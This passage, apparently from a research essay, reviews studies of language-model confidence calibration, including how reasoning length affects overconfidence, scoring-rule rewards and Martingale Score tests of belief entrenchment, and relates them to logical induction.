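The most direct way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it for a probability along with its answer. This works with any chatbot, but the number is just more generated text, and training can push it up regardless of accuracy. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model with a reward only for right answers. On a version of HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers combine facts from several paragraphs, the model got 63% right. Its calibration error and Brier score were both 0.37, which is what it would have scored by stating 100% confidence in every answer.

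A program can instead measure confidence by the probability that the model gave to the tokens of its answer. Once a chain of thought has reached "so it must be Paris", the next word is almost certain to be "Paris" whether or not that is right, so this probability tends to be too high. In the same experiment, the token probabilities had a calibration error of 0.36. They were still useful for ranking answers, with an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.50 for the stated probabilities. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

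Testers can also measure confidence by asking the same question many times and taking the share of samples that agree. This takes much more computation, and a mistake the model always repeats gets 100% agreement. Since Althoubi found that wrong answers match more often with reasoning switched on, agreement may become more misleading as models think longer.

Researchers who can read a model's internal numbers can train a probe, a simple classifier that uses them to predict whether the model's answer is right. A probe does not depend on the model's choice of words, but it may learn patterns that hold only for its training questions. Damani and colleagues trained a probe on HotpotQA that had a calibration error of 0.10 on that dataset and an average of 0.38 across six other sets of questions.

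Finally, a second model can act as judge. In the olympiad experiment by Dahal and colleagues, separate verdicts on the proofs ranked them far better than the workers' own ratings did. But a judge can also rate answers too highly. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave each model's chain of thought to a fresh copy of the same model and asked it to look for flaws. This made o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 less overconfident, but it made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident, nearly doubling the share of its answers rated between 0.90 and 0.95. When the prompt did not mention flaws, average calibration across the models got slightly worse.

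### Evidence that thinking improves calibration

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning models built on the same base models, all with about 32 billion weights. Each model answered a question, assessed its confidence, and picked one of ten bands, from "almost no chance" (0–0.1) to "almost certain" (0.9–1.0). Across six sets of questions, the reasoning models did better on every measure of calibration in 33 of 36 comparisons.

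In the three exceptions, the non-reasoning model had the better AUROC. The researchers traced this to the multiple-choice format, where an answer that is not among the options must be wrong. The non-reasoning models usually reported 95% confidence if the answer they had worked out was among the options. If it was not, they picked the closest option and reported 85%.

A chain of thought does little for accuracy on the trivia questions, which makes them more informative than the exams. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct got 71.8% right with a calibration error of 0.129. R1-Distill-Qwen, a reasoning model built on the same base, got 72.7% right with an error of 0.042. The non-reasoning model put more than 80% of its answers in the top two confidence bands, while the reasoning model spread its answers more widely, though its confidence rarely fell below 55%. On NonambigQA, another set of factual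 questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was 7 points less accurate than its non-reasoning counterpart but had a lower calibration error, 0.209 against 0.246.

Most of these pairs differ in training as well as in how they think. Qwen3 avoids this problem because the same weights can run with thinking on or off. Its reported error on TriviaQA fell from 0.207 to 0.063 with thinking on. But the published results for Qwen3 with thinking on match those for another model, QwQ, to three decimal places on every set of questions. One row is probably a copying error, so this comparison needs repeating.

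A better test is to interrupt a single model as it reasons. Yoon and colleagues cut each chain of thought after 0%, 10%, 20% and so on of its length, and asked for an answer and a confidence level at each point. The reasoning models' Brier scores improved steadily along the chain. The non-reasoning models showed no such trend, and on NonambigQA they scored best with no chain.

The researchers then removed parts of R1-Distill-Qwen's finished chains, mostly by having GPT-4.1 rewrite them, and asked the model for its answer and confidence again. The table shows the results on TriviaQA.

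| Chain given to the model | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full chain | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the passage about its own confidence | 72.2% | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without hedges such as "I think" or "maybe" | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| No chain | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Removing the alternatives and backtracking from the chain of thought did not change accuracy, but it roughly quadrupled the calibration error, making it slightly worse than with no chain of thought. Removing the model's assessment of its own confidence made little difference, so most of the benefit came from working on the question. Without the hedges, the model gave almost every answer a confidence of either 95% or 65%. This made it overconfident, but the two levels separated right answers from wrong ones better than its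 original range of confidence levels did.

GPT-4.1 edited the chains to keep only the text that supported the final answer, so they differ somewhat from what a less thoughtful model would have written. A human reading such a one-sided account would also become too confident. The experiment therefore shows that the model's stated confidence responds to the doubts written in its chain, but it is weaker evidence about where good calibration comes from.

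Extending the chains of reasoning models with "Wait" did not reliably improve calibration, which suggests that length alone is not enough. However, three examples of exploratory reasoning in the prompt were enough to cut the calibration error of the non-reasoning GLM-4 on TriviaQA from 0.150 to 0.029.

### Evidence that thinking makes models overconfident

Mei and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at low, medium and high effort on five sets of questions. They conclude that deeper reasoning makes models more overconfident, although in their results higher effort improved both accuracy and calibration on average. On GPQA, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8 points and lowered calibration error by 5.5. On SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, accuracy rose a little and calibration error rose much more.

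More effort probably raised confidence on both sets of questions, and calibration error fell only where accuracy rose faster than confidence. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its calibration error equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. On GPQA, accuracy rose by 10.8 points but calibration error fell by only 5.5, so average confidence must have risen by about 5 points.

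A lower calibration error is therefore also poor evidence that a model has become better at judging its own answers. A model whose confidence is always 95% will look better calibrated whenever it gets more questions right. Across the five sets of questions, the correlation between accuracy and calibration error was almost exactly −1 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, as one would expect from a model whose confidence barely changes with difficulty. The correlation was weaker for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at −0.69.

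On questions that a model got wrong at every effort level, calibration error rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude between low and high effort. Accuracy on these questions is zero by definition, so the error is just the average confidence, and any rise in confidence makes calibration worse.

Even a perfectly calibrated model can fail this test. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. After short thinking, it gives every answer a confidence of 0.6 and gets 60 right, and after long thinking, it gives every answer 0.9 and gets 90 right. On the ten questions it got wrong both times, its calibration error has risen from 0.6 to 0.9. The unbiasedness theorem in logical induction allows statements to be selected by topic or credence, but the selection can't use knowledge of the answers. Still, the rise for o3-mini shows that extra effort did not help it recognise these mistakes.

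Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, found a larger effect using a different measure. Reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) often label a statement with a confidence level, such as "medium confidence", which reflects the quality of the evidence and how much experts agree. The researchers hid the labels on 300 statements and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose between low, medium, high and very high. They scored these levels from 0 to 3 and compared the model's average with the experts'.

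By this measure, Gemini was 6% overconfident with no thinking and 21.3% overconfident with a budget of 384 tokens. Its accuracy on the climate labels rose from 41.7% to 45.0% with budgets of 64 to 192 tokens, fell to 35.7% at 768, and was back at 41.7% with the maximum budget of 24,576. On a similar task, which used an international agency's ratings of how strong the evidence is that something causes cancer, overconfidence rose from 15.6% to 35.6% as the budget grew from 0 to 320 tokens.

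These figures describe the model's estimate of how strongly experts believe a statement, not how sure it is of its own answer. A model could choose "very high" for a statement while giving itself only a 40% chance of having picked the right label. Thinking also can't do much to recover a label that depended on evidence the model has never seen. Gemini's accuracy rose to 88.3% when it could search the web, but the published reports contain the labels, so the search may have found them. The drift towards higher levels is still a fault, because a reasoner with no new evidence has no reason to move so consistently in one direction.

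In *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) argue from results on 47 trick questions that longer reasoning can make models overconfident. But Llama-3.1-8B, the only model they tested at every reasoning budget, had its lowest reported calibration error (0.015) at the largest budget. That figure cannot be right, because the model's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 24.5 percentage points at that budget, and calibration error can't be smaller than this gap. However, the gap was also smallest at the largest budget.

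### Commitment to an early answer

Hiremath and Hiremath's explanation is more useful than their data. In their account, a model settles on an answer in the first few tokens of its chain of thought. Every later token depends on the text so far, so the rest of the chain tends to support that answer. The model then bases its confidence on how consistent the chain is, so more tokens add apparent support without changing whether the answer is right.

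A reasoner who does this makes a specific mistake about evidence. An argument for an answer counts in its favour only to the extent that the argument would have been harder to find if the answer were wrong. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 in its answer and then checks it. A right answer passes the check 95% of the time. If a wrong answer passes only half the time, a pass should raise the credence to

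0.6 × 0.95 / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5) ≈ 0.74.

If the model's reasoning can also lead it to pass 90% of wrong answers, the same formula gives only 0.61. Twenty more checks that repeat the same reasoning add no evidence, but they make the chain look much more convincing.

The account is too strong if it means literally that the first few tokens fix the outcome. More thinking improved V4.1-Flash's accuracy on Apex, and confidence can fall partway through a chain. In one chain that Yoon and colleagues followed token by token, R1-Distill-Qwen had the right answer, Cleisthenes, throughout. Its confidence rose when it recalled a supporting fact, dropped when it considered Pericles, and recovered once it had ruled Pericles out.

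Models can also lose confidence in a wrong answer. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained models to state their confidence before and after thinking. In one problem, a person has flu, and after two rounds of infection a total of 196 people have been infected. The model has to find how many people each carrier infects per round. The right equation is (1 + x)² = 196, so x is 13. The model's equation left out the people the first person infects in the second round, and gave about 13.5. The model tried 13 and 14, and neither fitted. It answered 14 without correcting the equation, but its confidence fell from 0.8 to 0.3.

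Early commitment may still explain some overconfidence. After GPT-4.1 removed every alternative from the chains, they roughly resembled what a fully committed model would write, and they produced poor calibration. But models can also fail by abandoning a right answer instead of committing to it, as they often did on Gema and colleagues' counting questions after considering the right answer early.

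A model can use the language of revision without revising well. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) examined 15,282 reasoning chains from 15 models. Training for long reasoning made self-correction, hypothesis testing and admissions of uncertainty more common, but these were not the behaviours most strongly associated with correct answers. Calibrated confidence had one of the strongest positive associations, while admissions of uncertainty often had a negative association or none. These are only associations, and a model may hedge more simply because a question is hard.

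### Rewards that score the stated probability

With the usual reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a lucky guess earns as much as a solid proof, and the model loses nothing by stating 100% for both. Damani and colleagues subtract a penalty based on the Brier score. If the model gives an answer with stated confidence q, the reward is

1 − (q − 1)² if the answer is right,

0 − q² if it is wrong.

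One might worry that a model could avoid the penalty by giving answers that are certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. To see why this doesn't pay, suppose an answer has a probability p of being right. The average reward works out as

p² − (q − p)².

The second term disappears when q equals p, so the model does best by stating the true probability. The reward is then p², which is largest for the answer most likely to be right. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the model earns 0.49 on average by stating 0.7, but 0.40 by stating 1. A deliberately wrong answer earns 0.

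The logarithmic score lacks this second property. It also rewards honest probabilities, but it has no lower limit. With it in the reward, an answer with a 50% chance of being correct, reported with 50% confidence, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would earn 0, so training would favor the wrong answer. Damani and colleagues proved that bounded scoring rules, with suitable weights, avoid this problem.

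They also point out that once a model has given its answer, the answer is either right or wrong. The probability p makes sense only for a predictor with limited information or computation, and for a mathematics problem it expresses logical uncertainty.

The new reward lowered the calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.03, while accuracy was 62.1% instead of 63.0%. The researchers had removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of these questions, so a model had to recognize missing evidence as well as reason from what remained. In a similar comparison on mathematics problems, the reward lowered the error from 0.26 to 0.10.

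The benefit carried over only partly to other subjects. On six sets of questions unlike HotpotQA, training with the ordinary reward raised the average calibration error from 0.40 to 0.46, while training with the new reward lowered it to 0.21. That is still large, about the error of a model that gives 90% confidence and is right 69% of the time.

*ConfTuner* applies the same principle without reinforcement learning. It fine-tunes a model on a version of the Brier score computed from the probabilities the model gives to different confidence tokens, so the training examples don't need "correct" confidence levels.

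### Confidence before and after thinking

Before thinking, a model can estimate only its chance of solving a problem, but afterwards it can estimate the chance that its particular answer is correct. Finlay and colleagues argue that these two estimates need different training targets. If a model solves a problem in 24 of 32 attempts, CALIBER sets the target for its confidence before thinking to 24/32 = 0.75 in every attempt. The target for its confidence afterwards is 1 in the 24 successful attempts and 0 in the other eight.

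The researchers trained models with 7 billion and 30 billion weights on mathematics problems and compared CALIBER with simplified versions of earlier methods that ask for confidence only once. CALIBER's calibration error after thinking was 0.028 for the smaller model, compared with 0.059 for the best earlier method. For the larger model, the errors were 0.022 and 0.023, which is no real difference. With the ordinary reward, the error was 0.211 for the smaller model and 0.162 for the larger. The smaller model got 78.9% right with that reward, so its error was again that of a model that always states 100% confidence.

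The earlier method that scored 0.023 had an AUROC of only 0.508. It gave nearly every answer the same confidence, close to its overall accuracy. CALIBER's AUROC was 0.797.

Finlay and colleagues report average confidence separately for right and wrong answers. The overall averages in the table weight these two figures by the share of answers each model got right and wrong.

| Model and questions | Confidence before thinking | Confidence after thinking | Accuracy |
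|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, mathematics | 75% | 77% | 78% |
| 7B, GPQA | 52% | 43% | 38% |
| 7B, TriviaQA | 59% | 71% | 63% |
| 7B, SimpleQA | 37% | 35% | 5% |
| 30B, mathematics | 93% | 83% | 82% |
| 30B, GPQA | 89% | 59% | 58% |
| 30B, TriviaQA | 89% | 68% | 57% |
| 30B, SimpleQA | 88% | 45% | 5% |

Before thinking, the larger model's confidence was about 90% on everything, including obscure facts that it almost never got right. Thinking brought its average confidence close to its accuracy on mathematics and GPQA, and roughly halved it on SimpleQA. Thinking also widened the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers. On mathematics, average confidence before thinking was 94% for right answers and 91% for wrong ones. After thinking, it was 87% and 65%.

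Among these experiments, this is the clearest case of thinking correcting overconfidence. But an observer who knew the model's habits could have predicted the fall in confidence, which violates the martingale property. The Martingale Score tests for a related pattern. The smaller model's starting confidence was much closer to the truth on mathematics, and it varied between subjects. That may be because the smaller model was trained only on its confidence before thinking for 400 of its 500 steps, while the larger one was trained this way for 100.

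On TriviaQA, by contrast, thinking made the smaller model's average confidence slightly less accurate. It was 4 points too low before thinking and 8 points too high afterwards, even though the same training had made thinking useful on mathematics.

To check whether the choice of targets mattered, the researchers also swapped them. On mathematics, the smaller model had slightly lower error with the swapped targets (0.024 against 0.028). On the three unfamiliar sets of questions, CALIBER had lower error than the swapped version for both models, with the largest relative difference for the larger model on GPQA (0.025 against 0.143). These results are more trustworthy than those on mathematics, because the researchers had used the mathematics test questions to choose which saved version of each model to report.

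### How training changes the meaning of confidence

In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) studied how different kinds of training alter the confidence implicit in a model's token probabilities, whereas CALIBER's models learned to state probabilities. They trained three copies of a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on the same mixture of problems. One copy imitated correct chains written by a larger model. Another learned by reinforcement learning with the usual reward for right answers. The third learned by on-policy distillation, in which the smaller model writes its own chains and the larger model supplies its own token probabilities at each step.

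Their measure of confidence is high when the model strongly favours one next token and low when several are about equally likely. It can only rank questions or answers, because it is not a probability of being right and so cannot be too high or too low in the way a stated 90% can.

Before the model did any thinking, the researchers used this number to predict whether a vote over many samples would solve the problem. After the model had finished thinking, they averaged the number over each complete chain and held a vote among only the most confident 10% of chains. The table gives averages over four mathematics tests.

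| Training | AUROC before thinking | Accuracy, ordinary vote | Accuracy, vote among most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Imitation | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

After reinforcement learning, the model's confidence before thinking tended to be higher on the problems it would fail. At the start of a chain, confidence was almost the same for right and wrong attempts, but it diverged once the model had chosen an approach. By the end, using confidence to pick out good chains beat the ordinary vote by 5.4 points. Committing to an approach made confidence more informative here, contrary to what the lock-in account would suggest.

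The distilled model fits that account much better. Its correct chains began with higher confidence than its wrong ones, but later in the reasoning the wrong chains had higher confidence. Keeping only the chains with the highest confidence therefore discarded correct answers. Measuring confidence on only the first 60% of each chain reduced the damage, but the result was still worse than an ordinary vote.

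These results cover only one small base model and only mathematics, and three of the four tests are short competition exams. They still show that training can reverse the relation between length and confidence, because the three copies started from the same weights and were given the same problems. A developer might use a model's confidence before it thinks to decide how much thinking each problem gets. This would help with the distilled model but hurt with the model trained by reinforcement learning.

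### Why the results differ

Much of the conflict between results comes from differences in the questions tested. Extra thinking raises accuracy on problems that can be solved by deduction, so an overconfident model looks better calibrated even if it is no better at estimating its own reliability. On recall questions, accuracy hardly changes, so any change in confidence directly affects calibration error. Yoon and colleagues found that calibration improved on one set of recall questions, TriviaQA, but Mei and colleagues found that it got worse on another, SimpleQA.

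The amount of thinking probably explains part of this disagreement. Calibration improved on TriviaQA when a full chain was compared with none or with part of one, but declined on SimpleQA when high effort was compared with low. A short search of memory can reveal that two names seem equally plausible, which is a good reason to be less sure. If the model never learned the fact, a longer search can only produce more text about the candidates. This explanation fits the finding that "Wait" did not reliably improve calibration. It does not fit the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose overconfidence grew within the first few hundred tokens. However, that model's task was to guess the experts' confidence, not its own.

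Training had the largest effect on calibration. Changing the reward cut the calibration error on HotpotQA by 0.34, several times the 5.5-point improvement from raising the effort on GPQA. The reported overconfidence of reasoning models may therefore come more from the usual reward for right answers than from long chains of thought.

Training with a scoring rule is also the closest counterpart to what keeps a logical inductor calibrated. Suppose an inductor keeps assigning 0.9 to statements that are true only 70% of the time. A trader can sell shares in them at 90 cents and gain 20 cents per share on average, and its growing wealth lets it push the price down. A model that states 0.9 when it is right 70% of the time earns (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04 less reward on average than if it stated 0.7, so training pushes its stated confidence down. But the pressure on the model ends when training does, while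 new traders keep testing the inductor for as long as it runs.

The inductor's guarantee is also much broader, because it covers every efficient rule for selecting statements, as long as the answers arrive in time. A rule as simple as selecting questions about obscure facts is enough to find overconfident answers from CALIBER's larger model. Even after thinking, its confidence on SimpleQA was 40 points above its accuracy.

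In another respect, the theorems set a weaker standard than these experiments. Recurring calibration holds only in the long run, so credences in a fixed set of questions need not become better calibrated with each extra hour of computation. A temporary rise in a language model's calibration error therefore does not by itself distinguish the model from a logical inductor.

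## Predictable changes of mind and inconsistent probabilities

Suppose a language model's credences above one half usually rise when it thinks for longer. If the model trades at prices equal to its credences, someone who sees only its first credence can make a profit. They buy shares in a claim at 80 cents after the model has thought briefly, then sell them back after it has thought for longer, at a price that is higher on average. A logical inductor expects no net update, so efficient traders eventually can't make this kind of profit from it. Researchers test whether the same is true of a language model by comparing its credences early and late in a chain of thought.

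### How far credences should move

The martingale property requires changes of credence to average out to zero, and this also determines how large they should be. Let P be a model's first credence in a claim and Q its later one. If the property holds, then among all the claims with a given P, the average of Q is P. The average of P × Q is then the same as the average of P², so

E[(Q − P)²] = E[Q²] − 2E[PQ] + E[P²] = E[Q²] − E[P²].

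P and Q also have the same overall average, so the right-hand side equals

E[P(1 − P)] − E[Q(1 − Q)].

The uncertainty in a credence P can be measured by P(1 − P), which is 0.25 at a credence of one half and 0 at certainty. The average squared change in credence should equal the average fall in uncertainty, and a tester can check this without knowing which claims are true.

If the credences are also calibrated, the average Brier score is E[P(1 − P)] before the extra thinking and E[Q(1 − Q)] after it. The expected fall in the score therefore equals the expected squared change. Suppose a model starts at 0.5 on every claim, and thinking takes it to 0.9 on half of them and 0.1 on the rest. The squared change is 0.4² = 0.16, which equals the fall in the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.09.

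If the model instead goes from 0.5 to 0.9 and back to 0.5, its squared changes add up to 0.32 but its uncertainty has not fallen. The economists Augenblick and Rabin developed a test based on excess movement, which is the sum of the squared changes minus the fall in uncertainty. A single swing may be due to chance, but if excess movement is positive on average over many claims, the reasoner's credences move more than its information justifies, and if it is negative, they move too little.

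### The Martingale Score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, fitted a straight line through many pairs of early and later credences,

Q − P = M × P + c,

and called the slope M the Martingale Score. If the martingale property holds, M is zero apart from sampling error. If M is positive, high credences tend to rise relative to low ones, which is the pattern the trader needs. He and colleagues call this belief entrenchment and regard it as a statistical counterpart of confirmation bias, the human habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes.

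The researchers tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two versions of Llama 4 on three kinds of question. The first kind came from forecasting sites, and the second from r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post opinions and invite others to argue against them. For the third, the model had to accept or reject a paper submitted to a machine learning conference, given the abstract and the reviews. The models had no search tools, so any change of mind during the chain of thought came from thinking. They also varied the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a question. One version told the model to be critical of its own opinion, another told it to argue only for its existing belief, and a third condition had no system prompt.

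The credences came from a judge, GPT-4o, which read each chain of thought and recorded a probability for the start and end of each step.

The slope was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and type of question. The reported means were 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper review and 0.103 for the value questions from r/ChangeMyView. All three negative slopes were in paper review, and the reported mean uses their absolute values. With the signs restored, the mean is about 0.057. The table gives the signed slopes averaged over the six models.

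| Questions | No system prompt | Told to be critical | Told to argue one side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.031 | 0.018 | 0.062 |
| Value questions | 0.100 | 0.095 | 0.112 |
| Paper review | 0.086 | 0.087 | −0.002 |

These slopes apply to a single step of reasoning, so the trader's profit on each step is small. Take the forecasting slope of 0.037 and suppose that credences of 0.5 do not drift. The expected change from a credence of 0.8 is then

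0.037 × (0.8 − 0.5) ≈ 0.011,

so a share bought at 80 cents sells for about 81.1 cents one step later. If the same slope applied at each of ten steps, the distance from one half would grow by 3.7% each time. The price would reach about 0.5 + 0.3 × 1.037¹⁰ ≈ 0.93, and the trader would gain 13 cents. On the value questions, the first step alone would bring in about 3 cents.

He and colleagues also ran debates, in which two copies of a model argued opposite sides. On forecasting questions, 12 of the 18 debate slopes were negative, and none of the 18 differed significantly from zero, so having to consider both sides seems to remove the effect on these questions. In paper review, however, most debate slopes were larger than the corresponding single-chain slopes.

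On forecasting questions, combinations of model and prompt with slopes further from zero had worse Brier scores. The Brier score was slightly below 0.25, the score for answering 0.5 to everything, when the slope was about zero, and above 0.25 when the slope was about 0.04. The link held up when He and colleagues controlled for the model, the prompt and other factors, but it is a correlation across a few dozen experimental conditions. They did not find the link in paper review, and they suggest that acceptance decisions are too noisy to serve as the right answers. Despite the entrenchment, reasoning moved credences slightly closer to the truth on average.

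### What a positive slope can mean

He and colleagues interpret a positive slope as stubbornness, but thinking that corrects an underconfident first answer also produces one. Suppose a model starts with a credence of 0.7 in half its claims and 0.3 in the other half, and thinking moves these to 0.9 and 0.1. The change is +0.2 at 0.7 and −0.2 at 0.3, so the slope is 0.4/0.4 = 1. The table shows two possible outcomes.

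| | True among claims that start at 0.7 | True among claims that start at 0.3 | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underconfident at first | 90% | 10% | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Stubborn later | 70% | 30% | 0.21 | 0.25 |

In the first case, extra thinking improves a poor first answer, while in the second it makes a calibrated first answer worse. The trader who buys at 70 cents and sells at 90 makes the same profit in both cases. A positive slope means that at least one of the two credences is wrong, but we need the outcomes to tell which.

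The link with Brier scores suggests stubbornness on the forecasting questions, since we wouldn't expect larger corrections of underconfidence to go with worse forecasts. A more direct test would regress the outcome, minus the first credence, on the first credence. If claims given a first credence of 0.7 come true 90% of the time, this slope is also positive, and the model was underconfident. The value questions have no outcomes, so the larger slopes there can't settle whether the models were stubborn or initially underconfident.

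If the score measures stubbornness, the one-sided prompt should raise it, because it tells the model to be stubborn. The prompt doubled the average slope on forecasting questions but hardly changed it on value questions, and in paper review the slope fell to about zero. A low score therefore doesn't guarantee open-minded reasoning. One possible reason the slope didn't rise in the last two cases is that a one-sided argument pushes the credence close to 0 or 1 in the first few lines, leaving it little room to move except back.

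GPT-4o, the judge, was instructed to give its own assessment as an independent observer, so the slopes partly measure how persuasive each chain is to a reader. Persuasiveness matters to people who read chatbots' arguments, but the model that wrote the chain might have reported different credences.

GPT-4o also received the whole chain at once, with instructions to base each credence only on the steps up to that point. If it didn't follow them fully, later steps could have influenced its estimate of the starting credence. Suppose a model starts at 0.5 on every claim and ends at 0.9 or 0.1. A judge that has seen the ending might estimate the start at 0.55 when the credence rises and 0.45 when it falls. Higher starting estimates would then go with rises and lower ones with falls, giving a positive slope even though the model made no error. Two human judges agreed well with GPT-4o, with correlations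 of 0.88 and 0.72, but they had the same task and could have made the same mistake.

Random errors in the readings have the opposite effect. If a judge reads a credence of 0.7 as 0.8 by chance, the next reading will probably be lower even if the model's view has not changed. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, worked out the size of this bias. For a perfectly rational reasoner whose credences have variance V across claims, independent reading errors with variance σ² give a slope of

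−σ² / (V + σ²)

instead of zero. If the credences have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the errors one of 0.05, the slope is −0.0025/0.0425 ≈ −0.06. Errors of this kind therefore can't explain the positive slopes that He and colleagues found, and may have hidden larger ones.

The score also misses uniform shifts. If every credence falls by 0.1 after thinking, the change is predictable, but the slope is zero because the fall doesn't depend on the starting credence. The fall in the larger CALIBER model's confidence after thinking was partly a uniform shift. To detect such shifts, a tester also has to check the average change.

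### Reasoning models and confirmation bias

DeepSeek R1 was the only one of the six models trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length, and it was the least entrenched. Its slope on the value questions averaged 0.051 over the three prompts, compared with 0.112 for the other five. He and colleagues note that they did not study this kind of training systematically, so their results mostly describe older models without it.

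Two later papers also suggest that training for longer reasoning reduces the problem, although both concern evidence from outside the model. *DERELAB* (2026) gave models evidence that conflicted with their earlier conclusions. It found significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning, but turning on Qwen3-32B's thinking mode suppressed the bias. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) had models propose tests of their own hypotheses and counted how many could prove the hypothesis wrong. Recent models with longer chains of thought proposed more such tests and solved more tasks. These models differ in many ways besides the length of their chains, so the comparison within Qwen3-32B is better evidence about the effect of thinking.

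### Overreaction to new results

Akke and colleagues found the opposite of entrenchment. They had five newer reasoning models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, search for the best combination of ingredients in chemistry and biology problems, such as the base, solvent and temperature for a reaction. In each of ten rounds, the model chose a few experiments and saw the results. GPT-5-mini then read that model's chain of thought and estimated how likely the model thought each ingredient was to be in the best combination.

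Before interpreting the scores, the researchers corrected them for reading errors. Their correction relies on an earlier reading of the same credence. If bₜ is the reading in round t, the corrected slope is

Cov(bₜ₊₁ − bₜ, bₜ₋₁) / Cov(bₜ, bₜ₋₁).

A random error in one round is unrelated to the errors in the next two, so it drops out of both covariances. In a simulation of a perfectly rational reasoner with noisy readings, the original Martingale Score was −0.035, which would wrongly suggest overreaction. The corrected score was 0.002, indistinguishable from zero. A separate correction removed a similar bias in excess movement.

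After these corrections, the language models still had negative slopes and positive excess movement in every round. Their credences moved too far in response to each batch of results and then tended to move back. The first batch moved them about three times as far as later ones did. The pattern persisted when the researchers disguised the problem by replacing the ingredients with cars, animals and trees, which kept the models from relying on chemical knowledge. The researchers found the same result when they inferred credences from the models' choices of experiment instead of from their chains of thought. Akke and colleagues conclude that entrenchment did not occur in their setting.

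This is compatible with the results of He and colleagues, whose models received no new data while they reasoned. The same model could become more confident in an opinion when it reasons without new data, then abandon that opinion too quickly when a new result arrives. A trader could exploit the first habit by buying bets on claims with high credences before the model reasons, and the second by betting against the model's latest change in credence after a new result. Only the first habit involves reasoning without new data, so the results of He and colleagues bear more directly on logical uncertainty, even though Akke and colleagues tested newer models and measured them more carefully.

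### Beliefs that drift and then settle

Errors in reading a model's credence disappear if the tester can calculate it exactly. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, did this for multiple-choice questions, where the model's probabilities for the tokens A, B, C and so on give its credence in each option. They told two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, to answer the same question repeatedly in one conversation, and tracked how the probabilities changed as earlier answers accumulated.

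A model's own earlier answers contain no new information about the question, so its average credences should stay the same. Instead, the credences drifted in a consistent direction over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Putting five independently sampled answers in the prompt at the start removed most of the drift, as did training the models to make their early probabilities match their later ones.

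However, the credences did not always improve. On one set of common-sense questions, Llama answered 78% correctly when asked once. When it answered repeatedly without the sampled answers, the option it chose most often was right only 50% of the time. The extra training reduced drift on all three sets of questions, but its effect on calibration was mixed. On a set of science questions, calibration error was 0.125 when the original model answered once. After the training, it was 0.194 with one sampled answer in the prompt and 0.085 with five. Kim and colleagues conclude that the martingale property is necessary for good credences but doesn't guarantee calibration.

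These models also wrote no reasoning between their answers, so repeating an answer was not the same as thinking about it. Kim and colleagues report a preliminary experiment in which the models wrote a solution with each answer, and their credences also became stable.

### Arbitrage between related claims

A trader can also profit from credences held at the same time if they are inconsistent with each other. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) used this to test language models in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They generated groups of logically related questions about future events, asked a model each question separately, and calculated the profit a trader could guarantee from the answers.

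In their version of the market, a trader moves the price of a claim from p₀ to p and collects log(p/p₀) dollars if the claim turns out true, or log((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)) if it turns out false. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 50% chance of winning and a 60% chance of not winning. The trader moves the two prices to about 45% and 55%, so that they add up to 100%, and earns about one cent whoever wins. In general, if a model gives p to a claim and q to its negation, the guaranteed profit is

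−2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)),

which is zero only if p + q = 1. Paleka and colleagues counted a check as failed if the guaranteed profit was at least one cent. The table shows how often OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed six of their ten checks.

| Check | Rule | Failed, questions from forecasting sites | Failed, questions from news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58% | 52% |
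| Paraphrase | The same question in other words gets the same answer | 56% | 53% |
| Consequence | If A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B) | 27% | 18% |
| And–or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 65% | 57% |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 66% |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | 47% | 45% |

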